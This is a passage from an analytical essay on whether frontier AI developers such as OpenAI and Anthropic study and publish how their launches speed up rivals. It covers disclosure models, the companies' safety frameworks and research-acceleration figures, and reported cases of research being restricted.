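Investors thus read silence as the worst possible news, and the developer publishes everything except perhaps the worst result.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper added a cost of publishing, such as giving useful information to competitors. If that cost is $20 billion, the developer publishes only results worth more than $940 billion. With a result worth exactly $940 billion, it would have $920 billion left after publishing. It would get the same amount by staying silent, because investors know that a silent developer's result is worth between $900 billion and $940 billion and assume the average. A fifth of possible results therefore stay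 private, and investors can't tell which of these are mediocre and which are terrible.

In Ronald Dye's 1985 paper, outsiders don't know whether the company has any information at all. A silent developer might be hiding a bad result, or it might never have run the study. The valuation that investors give a silent developer, in billions of dollars, is

s = [(1 − p) × 1,000 + p × r × m] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × r]

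Here p is the chance that the developer ran the study, r is the share of possible results worth less than s, and m is the average value of those results. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the study exists, s is about $983 billion, and if they think the chance is 10%, s is about $997 billion. In the 10% case, a developer with the worst possible result would lose only $3 billion by staying silent, compared with $100 billion if it published.

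Dye's model fits research on the race best, because outsiders have little idea which studies developers have run. In this model, a developer can still gain from running a study secretly, because it can publish a flattering result and withhold a bad one. When investors think there is a 50% chance that the developer has run a study, this option is worth about $34 billion on average.

Avoiding the study is the cheapest choice only under two further assumptions. The first is that the developer can't safely hide a bad result, because an employee might leak it or a court might order the company to disclose it. The second is that good results earn the developer little. Investors who bought shares for their growth may not pay much more for them after learning that a launch had no effect on rivals. Both assumptions seem reasonable for research on the race, but nobody has tested them.

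### What publishing might cost

A developer that already has an unfavourable finding and cares only about its own finances should publish when

B + q × h × V > f × V + C

V is the company's valuation and f is the percentage by which it would fall after publication. B covers the benefits of publishing, such as trust from customers and regulators, and C covers other costs, such as legal fees or help to competitors. If the developer withholds the finding, q is the chance that it comes out anyway and h is the percentage by which the valuation would then fall. h is probably larger than f, because the company would seem to have hidden something.

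Suppose that publishing a finding would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, or $10 billion. If the company withholds the finding, there is a 20% chance that it leaks and causes a 3% fall, so withholding has an expected cost of $6 billion. Publishing then makes financial sense only if B exceeds C by more than $4 billion. If the chance of a leak were above one in three, publishing would make financial sense even if B only equalled C.

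A developer that never ran the study has no finding to publish or leak, so it avoids both the $10 billion and the $6 billion. It also gives up B and anything useful it would have learned.

The 1% figure is only an example, and a real fall could be larger or too small to notice. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their IPO price on their first day of trading, so investors would have had trouble spotting the effect of a research paper that week.

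For an employee with $10 million in shares, a 1% fall is a loss of $100,000. She might get a well-regarded publication in return, but her colleagues would lose money and get nothing. That could bother her more than her own loss, especially if she has to work with them the next day. But an employee who believes that the race endangers everybody she knows may think the research is worth losing $100,000.

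The inequality omits people outside the company, who would bear most of the harm from a more dangerous race. A finding that cost shareholders $10 billion could be worth more than that to the public if it led to a rule that made a catastrophe slightly less likely, but the developer wouldn't receive that benefit. Anthropic's directors are supposed to take it into account, though their duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

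### When going slower pays

A finding about a developer's effect on its rivals would be worth more to the company if it could use the finding to make the race safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a theoretical model of when that is possible. This is the model that UChicago Harris describes, and it does not measure real companies.

Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, which firms believe would be enormously valuable. Investing in safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

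When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. In a simplified example that is not from the paper, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and its cuts to safety matter only if it wins. A firm without rivals gains nothing by going faster, since it will win anyway. With one equal rival, going 10% faster raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With nine equal rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. A firm therefore has more reason to cut safety for speed when it has more rivals.

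Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the risk of catastrophe makes the expected value of reaching AGI negative. Staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that somebody else caused, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

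More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the same threshold. When there are few firms, extra money can lower the risk because each firm can afford to spend more on safety as well as speed. Fundraising could therefore make a race safer if it has three developers but more dangerous if it has thirty.

A firm can gain by committing to go slower if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response. It gives up some of its lead, but it faces a lower risk of catastrophe, and every firm may end up better off. If the rivals don't believe the commitment, they won't slow down, and the cautious firm mostly falls behind. Anthropic seems to doubt that slowing down first would work. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as saying that it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

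If a developer's level 4 study found that its launches had hurried its competitors, it would have some reason to think that they could hurry less if it slowed down, although they might react more strongly to a launch than to a delay. Under the Chicago model, a self-interested developer therefore has a reason to run the study, even if it keeps the result private. Acting on the result would be harder, because competitors may not believe a promise to slow down from a company that would lose $30 billion by missing its performance targets.

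## What have developers published about their own effect on the pace?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about how fast they work but very little about how much they speed up anyone else. When a developer reports an eightfold rise in the code its engineers produce, the public learns something important about the race but can't tell from that figure whether a rival changed its plans.

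### OpenAI's early promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". On its own, that is a level 2 statement. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise takes the Charter to level 3 because it implies that OpenAI is itself competing.

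The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it wouldn't cover a case in which rivals were cutting their safety work to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to do its job, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It expected to need a lot of money for this, and committed to minimising conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

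OpenAI was more direct about money five years later. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, explained that OpenAI had capped its shareholders' returns because, without a cap, it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap ended with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

The promise to step aside may not have lasted either. OpenAI left it out of the new principles it issued in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had become "a much larger force in the world". The article is a weak source because it appears to be a repost. The original Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and it's unclear which document OpenAI would follow if a rival pulled ahead.

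### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI came closest to a level 4 study in March 2023, in the safety document it released with GPT-4. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

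OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to help it find out how the launch itself might affect the race. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as different timing, publicity or ways of selling access to the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. OpenAI judged the forecasters' expertise by their track record in forecasting competitions, so they were good at prediction in general but may not have known much about AI companies.

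The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter publicity strategy than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an earlier model. OpenAI qualified the second prediction, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has a limited effect when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It didn't name those launches, but ChatGPT, which had spread very quickly a few months earlier, is an obvious candidate.

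OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the day it published the forecasts, rather than waiting another six months, until about September. This doesn't mean that it overruled the forecasters, because predicting that a delay would slow the race is different from recommending one. Waiting would also have meant six fewer months of learning from users, and another company might have launched first with less care. OpenAI may have weighed all this and reached a sensible decision, but it didn't publish that part of its reasoning.

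OpenAI ran a second study, on GPT-4's effect on international stability, and concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also identified many background factors that can speed up AI development, including governments' innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export controls and know-how that passes between scientists.

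The main weakness of the published forecasting study is that it has no numbers. OpenAI gave the direction of the effect but not its size, and it didn't say how many forecasters took part or which indicators they predicted. The size matters because "would reduce acceleration" could describe a six-month delay that slowed OpenAI's rivals by a week, which would have been a poor trade, or by five months, which might have been an excellent one.

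Forecasts like these are also hard to check. Suppose the indicator is the number of comparable models that rivals release by the end of the year, and the forecasters expect four after a March launch and two after a September launch. If five appear, the March forecast was a little low, but the September forecast can't be checked because OpenAI launched in March.

Even so, OpenAI was right to ask how its launch might affect the race, and it asked beforehand, when the answer could still have made a difference. It publicly acknowledged that its launch date and publicity could speed up the race. It called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

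### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic took a position on its own influence in the same month. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It had also used the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic must therefore have believed that its papers and products could make other developers go faster. But it attached no estimate to the belief, which leaves the document at level 3. (If Reuters' later reporting on ChatGPT is right, even the unreleased Claude sped things up.)

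By 2026, Anthropic was using its effect on rivals to argue for a different policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

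Anthropic gave similar reasoning in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause because it would mostly change which company was in front. If a slowdown simply let the least cautious developers catch up, everybody could end up less safe.

This is a claim about Anthropic's effect on other companies, and testing it would take a level 4 study. Anthropic may well be right, and Gan's model of racing developers leads to a similar conclusion. But Anthropic published no estimate of how rivals would respond to a pause, and the claim gives it a reason not to pause. In 2023, OpenAI's forecasters thought a delay by one developer would help. The two views are compatible, because delaying a single launch is a much smaller step than pausing, and OpenAI had fewer close rivals in 2023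 than Anthropic had in 2026.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, similarly lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

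All three companies can therefore cite a rival's conduct as a reason to do less themselves. This is worrying because one company's lapse could spread to the others, but the stated reasons would make that spread easier to study. If Google DeepMind weakened a safeguard and OpenAI cited that as its reason for weakening one too, OpenAI's explanation would be better evidence of Google DeepMind's influence than any comparison of release dates. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge such an adjustment publicly.

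Other documents from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly concern what a model might do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last of which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. A race between developers would fit best under structural risks, but the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's risk framework covers malicious use and loss of control. Documents like these would not normally include a study of the race, so its absence is weak evidence that the three companies have never done one.

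### How fast the work goes inside

In May 2026, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, set out an agenda that included AI's role in AI research. Anthropic committed to publishing more "detailed information about how our work at Anthropic has sped up", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *When AI builds itself* followed in June. Its subject is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and it supported this with several measurements:

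- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts quantity and ignores quality.
- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought that the true gain was somewhat lower.
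- Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

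None of these is a measure of Anthropic's overall pace. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If writing code took half of all research time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, research would go only twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this problem when its staff couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

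These figures are even further from measuring an effect on other developers. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a fairly candid level 3 statement, but it covers how Anthropic would respond to its rivals and omits how they respond to Anthropic.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By its rating, Claude led 26% of the company's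 AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Alongside the index, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. The share was about 12% where AI itself was driving the research. Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research takes a lot of time but few chips.

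The safety share could become more useful than the 26%. The current figure covers only one week in July. If Anthropic published it every week, outsiders could check whether it fell when a rival was about to launch, which would show whether competition was taking effort away from safety work.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, reports that a check of how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety was also planned, but that Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusions from it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

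If this second-hand account is accurate, Anthropic made the redactions because it thinks that what it knows could make its rivals faster. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing, but withholding the information also makes Anthropic's influence harder for anyone else to measure. According to Globaia, METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

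### Where the computing power went

In December 2025, OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). It released its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic's index. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than in 2025.

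Like Anthropic, OpenAI was measuring itself, but one of its results is relevant to what happens when a developer holds back. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure systems. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

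Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power before OpenAI restricted its most worrying model, and that the total then fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers mostly used the chips for other models instead, which can still be much safer because those models were less capable. But pausing one model evidently slows a developer's research less than the announcement might suggest.

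A similar thing could happen between companies. If OpenAI delays a model, its customers might move to Anthropic, and Anthropic could use the extra revenue to buy more chips. A study would need to work out how much of OpenAI's restraint other companies cancel out in this way. OpenAI measured the equivalent figure for its own research within a month of the restrictions, which suggests that it has the skill and records to start on the harder industry-wide measurement.

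On the same day, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which says more about the company's motives than *Research acceleration* does. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research, especially in the short term.

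This is a strong level 3 statement. A senior person at a frontier developer concedes that the need to keep up shapes what his company works on, in an area where he sees serious danger. He also cites safety, hoping that automated researchers will help with alignment and arguing that defence will require powerful, aligned AI. But he describes only how the race affects OpenAI. Anthropic also has reasons to fear falling behind, presumably including OpenAI's progress, so each company could sincerely and correctly name the other as the source of the pressure.

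Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that it was odd for two publications to appear together. In one, OpenAI showed how quickly its research was speeding up, and in the other, its chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down.

### One figure, two audiences

Regulators can learn from the speed figures that they may have less time to prepare than they thought, while investors can learn that the next model may arrive sooner and that each engineer is producing more. A developer can therefore publish the figures as a sincere warning without displeasing its shareholders.

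In June, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was calling for an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public, and Tom's Hardware questioned whether the call was partly bluster. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too powerful to release publicly.

The sceptics have a point about incentives, but both companies also published results that a marketing department would probably have cut. Anthropic disclosed that its models usually lost to researchers who had chosen well. OpenAI disclosed that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* quotes Anthropic's stated motive for the September index, that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing down. This evidence counts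 against the idea that the companies publish only what flatters them, but it doesn't prove that money played no part in the choice of what to measure.

Even a level 4 finding might appeal somewhat to investors, because a company whose launch made two rivals hurry would seem to lead its market. Evidence of what the rivals gave up to hurry, such as half of their safety testing, would be damaging because it would give regulators a reason to step in.

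If fundraising affected what the companies published, the timing might show it. The table sets each document beside a nearby financial event.

| Date | Document | Highest level | Does it estimate an effect on rivals? | Nearby financial event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | 3 | No | OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit |
| February 2023 | OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | 3 | No | Microsoft announced a large investment in January |
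| March 2023 | Anthropic, *Core Views on AI Safety* | 3 | No | Anthropic raised $450 million in May |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 forecasts | 4 | Yes, but only its direction | Microsoft's investment in January |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 3 | No | Anthropic's valuation reached $380 billion that month |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | 3 | No | Anthropic raised $65 billion in May |
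| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI, *Research acceleration* | 1 | No | OpenAI raised $122 billion in March |
| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* | 3 | No | The same |
| 17 September 2026 | Anthropic, R&D Automation Index | 1 | No | Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October |

Anthropic's three documents from 2026 all came out in the same month as a major financial event or in the month before or after one. This is weak evidence that Anthropic timed them around those events, because the events were frequent. From February to November 2026, Anthropic had a funding round, a large investment agreement or a step towards its IPO in February, April, May, October and November. Eight of those ten months contained such an event or were next to a month that did. If Anthropic had picked three publication dates at random from that period, all three would have fallen in those eight months about half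 the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

We can therefore infer almost nothing about motive from the dates. Even a real correlation would be ambiguous, because a big improvement in Claude would give Anthropic something to report and investors a reason to buy shares at about the same time. The levels are a little more informative. The only document at level 4 is from 2023, when both companies were worth far less, even though the 2026 documents have much better data on the companies' own speed. But with only one early case, the change could easily be due to chance, for example because the person who thought of asking forecasters may have left.

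### Counting what company laboratories publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability. They compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

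The pattern fits the authors' suspicion that companies avoid topics that could hurt their products. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that alignment became more urgent as the models improved and researchers moved to it because they found it more interesting. Counting papers can't show which explanation is right because it leaves out unpublished studies, and a company with ten published papers on alignment may have completed ten studies or fifty.

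Such counts are also likely to miss research on the race. Most of the documents in the table are blog posts and policies, and OpenAI described its GPT-4 forecasts in three paragraphs of a long safety document. A researcher counting papers would get the same total for OpenAI even if it had never consulted the forecasters. A better count would include every kind of company document and record whether each estimates an effect on another developer. To learn what the companies chose not to publish, the researcher would also need their lists of proposed and abandoned studies.

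## What evidence is there that inconvenient research was withheld or softened?

Outsiders don't have lists of abandoned studies, so they rely on former employees and on insiders who talk to reporters. Four cases have received considerable press coverage. Two concern OpenAI staff who felt unable to publish what they wanted. The third concerns an OpenAI director whose paper angered the company's chief executive, and it is the only case involving research on the AI race. The fourth concerns stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind. There is fairly good evidence that some of this work met resistance or delay, but very little that investors were the cause.

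### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, such as job losses. Four unnamed sources said this had frustrated members of OpenAI's economic research team so much that at least two quit, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

One of them was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore's paraphrase, "propaganda arm", is harsher than the words WIRED's sources used. The many articles about this case mostly repeat WIRED's reporting, so they amount to one investigation.

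Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. Because OpenAI had put AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant only that a paper on job losses should also suggest what to do about them. That would be reasonable, but it could delay the paper for a long time if nobody had a good remedy.

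OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. But a team can publish more papers overall while publishing fewer unwelcome ones, so this only partly answers the allegation. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology. One of the company's recent reports found that AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

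Landymore writes that, with so much investment at stake, OpenAI has "billions of reasons" to avoid findings that would shake public confidence in AI. This is his own inference, and he doesn't attribute it to any of WIRED's sources.

Investors also probably wouldn't want OpenAI to hide job losses. If an AI agent could do a $60,000 job for $10,000 a year, an employer that replaced a worker with it would become the developer's customer. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work, and Anthropic has had no trouble raising money. The warnings did lose it some goodwill in Washington, where David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation.

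Political caution explains the reported behaviour at least as well as investor pressure does. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former political crisis manager. An economist whose work goes through the people who handle government relations might well feel some pressure to be upbeat, even without any involvement from investors.

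OpenAI has since published some research on jobs at risk, including an April 2026 study in which its economists put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher near-term risk of elimination. They thought even these jobs were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. Morningstar reports the figure as "just 18%", though it could also have been described as "nearly one job in five". OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects. That is sensible advice, but it lets the company choose which error to worry about more.

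### A programme for outside economists

In June 2026, OpenAI started the Economic Research Exchange, a programme to support outside economists. It offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved data on how people use its products (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had listed 14 projects, led by researchers at universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley.

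The researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI and take any publication through an agreed OpenAI review. OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using private data. The fourth could mean anything from correcting a misleading comparison to asking for a paragraph on AI's benefits. The call for proposals doesn't specify whether OpenAI can block a paper, though the researchers' contracts may.

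The programme makes it harder to argue that OpenAI avoids the subject of jobs altogether. Its ten suggested topics include displaced workers, people who aren't benefiting from AI, and the concentration of market power. None concerns the effect of OpenAI's launches on other developers. An economist could propose that topic, since the list isn't exhaustive, but the Exchange wants projects based on data about the use of OpenAI's tools. Those data might show that customers had left for a rival, but not why the rival had changed its launch date.

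### Cunningham's later paper

After leaving OpenAI, Cunningham joined METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's research speed. He then led work on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI, a subject much closer to the race than job losses (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

They want to know whether progress could go on accelerating if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their basic model, that happens when

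a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. It can be low because people tend to find the easy improvements first. AI's contribution is b × c. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI models become c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by b%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.5 and c is 1. If b is 0.4, the total is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. If b is 0.6, the total is 1.1, so progress reinforces itself and keeps accelerating until something else, such as data or computing power, becomes a bottleneck.

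Cunningham and his co-authors made a rough estimate with real data, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The authors therefore think AI hasn't reached this threshold, but that the effect has been growing and could reach it soon. Two of them call the estimate "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

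The paper lists data that its authors would like AI companies to publish. They had no data on how much the companies spend on running AI models for their own research, which left one of the most important quantities very uncertain. They also wanted to know how much computing power companies had used to train each model since 2024, and how many of their staff are researchers. Some of the requests would take very little effort to meet. For example, a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

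None of this proves that OpenAI stopped Cunningham from doing the research there, and there is no public evidence that he proposed it or that a manager refused. At OpenAI, he had co-written a study of how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. METR measures how capable AI systems are, so he may have changed subjects because he changed jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI also published figures on its own research speed, so it didn't treat the whole subject as off limits.

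The paper also isn't a level 4 study. Its core model contains no rival developers, so it can't be used to test whether a launch by OpenAI made Anthropic hurry. Its main result, that AI isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, wouldn't have been especially awkward for OpenAI because it might even reassure regulators.

The paper does show that the researcher who complained went on to do serious work on the pace of AI, which makes it harder to dismiss him as uninterested in the rigorous research he said was under strain. It also shows that a researcher who leaves gives up access to internal data, because METR could let him publish but couldn't give him the companies' spending records.

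### What Miles Brundage said

Miles Brundage expected the same trade-off when he left OpenAI in October 2024. In more than six years there, he led policy research and then advised executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Until shortly before he left, his group included the economists whose later complaints reached WIRED.

His evidence is more direct than WIRED's because he described his own experience under his own name. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. He hadn't always agreed with the company's position on reviews, though he thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. But he wrote that, for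 him, "the constraints have become too much".

He also said he was leaving because he wanted to be less biased, lacked time for some of the topics he cared about, and had finished much of what he had set out to do at OpenAI. He couldn't say which reason mattered most.

Review can restrict research even if nobody intends to suppress it. Suppose a paper needs approval from legal, security, policy and communications staff, and each group approves 80% of the papers it sees. If they decide independently, only 41% of papers would get all four approvals (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A researcher who saw most of her papers rejected might soon stop proposing the ones most likely to cause arguments.

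An OpenAI spokesperson said of Brundage that the company was "excited to learn from his work", according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. The quoted statement didn't address the limits on publishing. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he hadn't decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. A company determined to bury his research would be unlikely to offer to pay for it, although a researcher who depends on a company's money may also be slower to criticise it.

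Brundage cared about the race, and wrote that developers cut corners partly because they assume others will too and have no way to check. The teams he led also drove OpenAI's first several system cards, presumably including GPT-4's, which contained forecasts of how the launch would affect racing. His departure could be one reason no similar study has followed, since OpenAI lost someone who knew how to get such work published. But he didn't identify any paper on the race that OpenAI had blocked.

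The evidence about money is much weaker. Brundage accepted that people are right to question policy ideas from the industry because of "financial conflicts of interest", but he was making a general point, not describing a decision about one of his papers. Meyer mentions that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, but also suggests that Brundage may have left because several senior policy people OpenAI had hired, including Chatterji, had taken over parts of his job.

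### The complaint about *Decoding Intentions*

A year before Brundage left, OpenAI's leaders quarrelled over *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that did concern the race. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in October 2023. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was both an OpenAI board member and CSET's strategy director.

CSET presents the paper as a study of costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender can't go back on without losing money, reputation or political standing. They matter in a race because a rival has little reason to believe a promise that can be broken without loss. Toner and her co-authors discussed how AI companies send such signals. They criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have triggered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was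 boardroom power struggle*. They praised Anthropic for initially holding back Claude.

This comes close to level 4 because it concerns how a particular launch affected other companies, but it doesn't measure the effect. It may also need a correction, because if later reporting about the unreleased Claude and the timing of ChatGPT is right, the restraint the paper praised may have helped start the rush it criticised.

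Sam Altman reprimanded Toner. Futurism reports that, in an email obtained by the New York Times, he complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company. The investigation, which had become public that July, was examining whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information (Hamilton, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*).

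Altman also tried to remove Toner from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which relays the Times's reporting. The New Yorker, citing one person familiar with the events, reported that he had played directors against each other to get her removed. Toner then joined the directors who dismissed Altman in November, but he returned within five days.

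This complaint is the best documented of the four because of the email, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI withheld research. Georgetown had already published the paper, and OpenAI had no obvious power to stop it. Altman's concern was also reasonable, because a regulator could quote a director's criticism against her own company. Still, an OpenAI researcher who saw a director nearly lose her seat over such a paper might have hesitated to write a similar one.

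Altman's stated worry was about a regulator. This doesn't show that money was behind the reprimand, even though an investigation could eventually hurt OpenAI's valuation. Almost anything that worries a chief executive can eventually affect the valuation, and if every such worry counted as indirect investor pressure, no evidence could ever show that investors weren't the reason. Showing that money was the reason would take more specific evidence, such as a message in which Altman worried about how the paper would affect a funding round.

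### Google DeepMind's embargo

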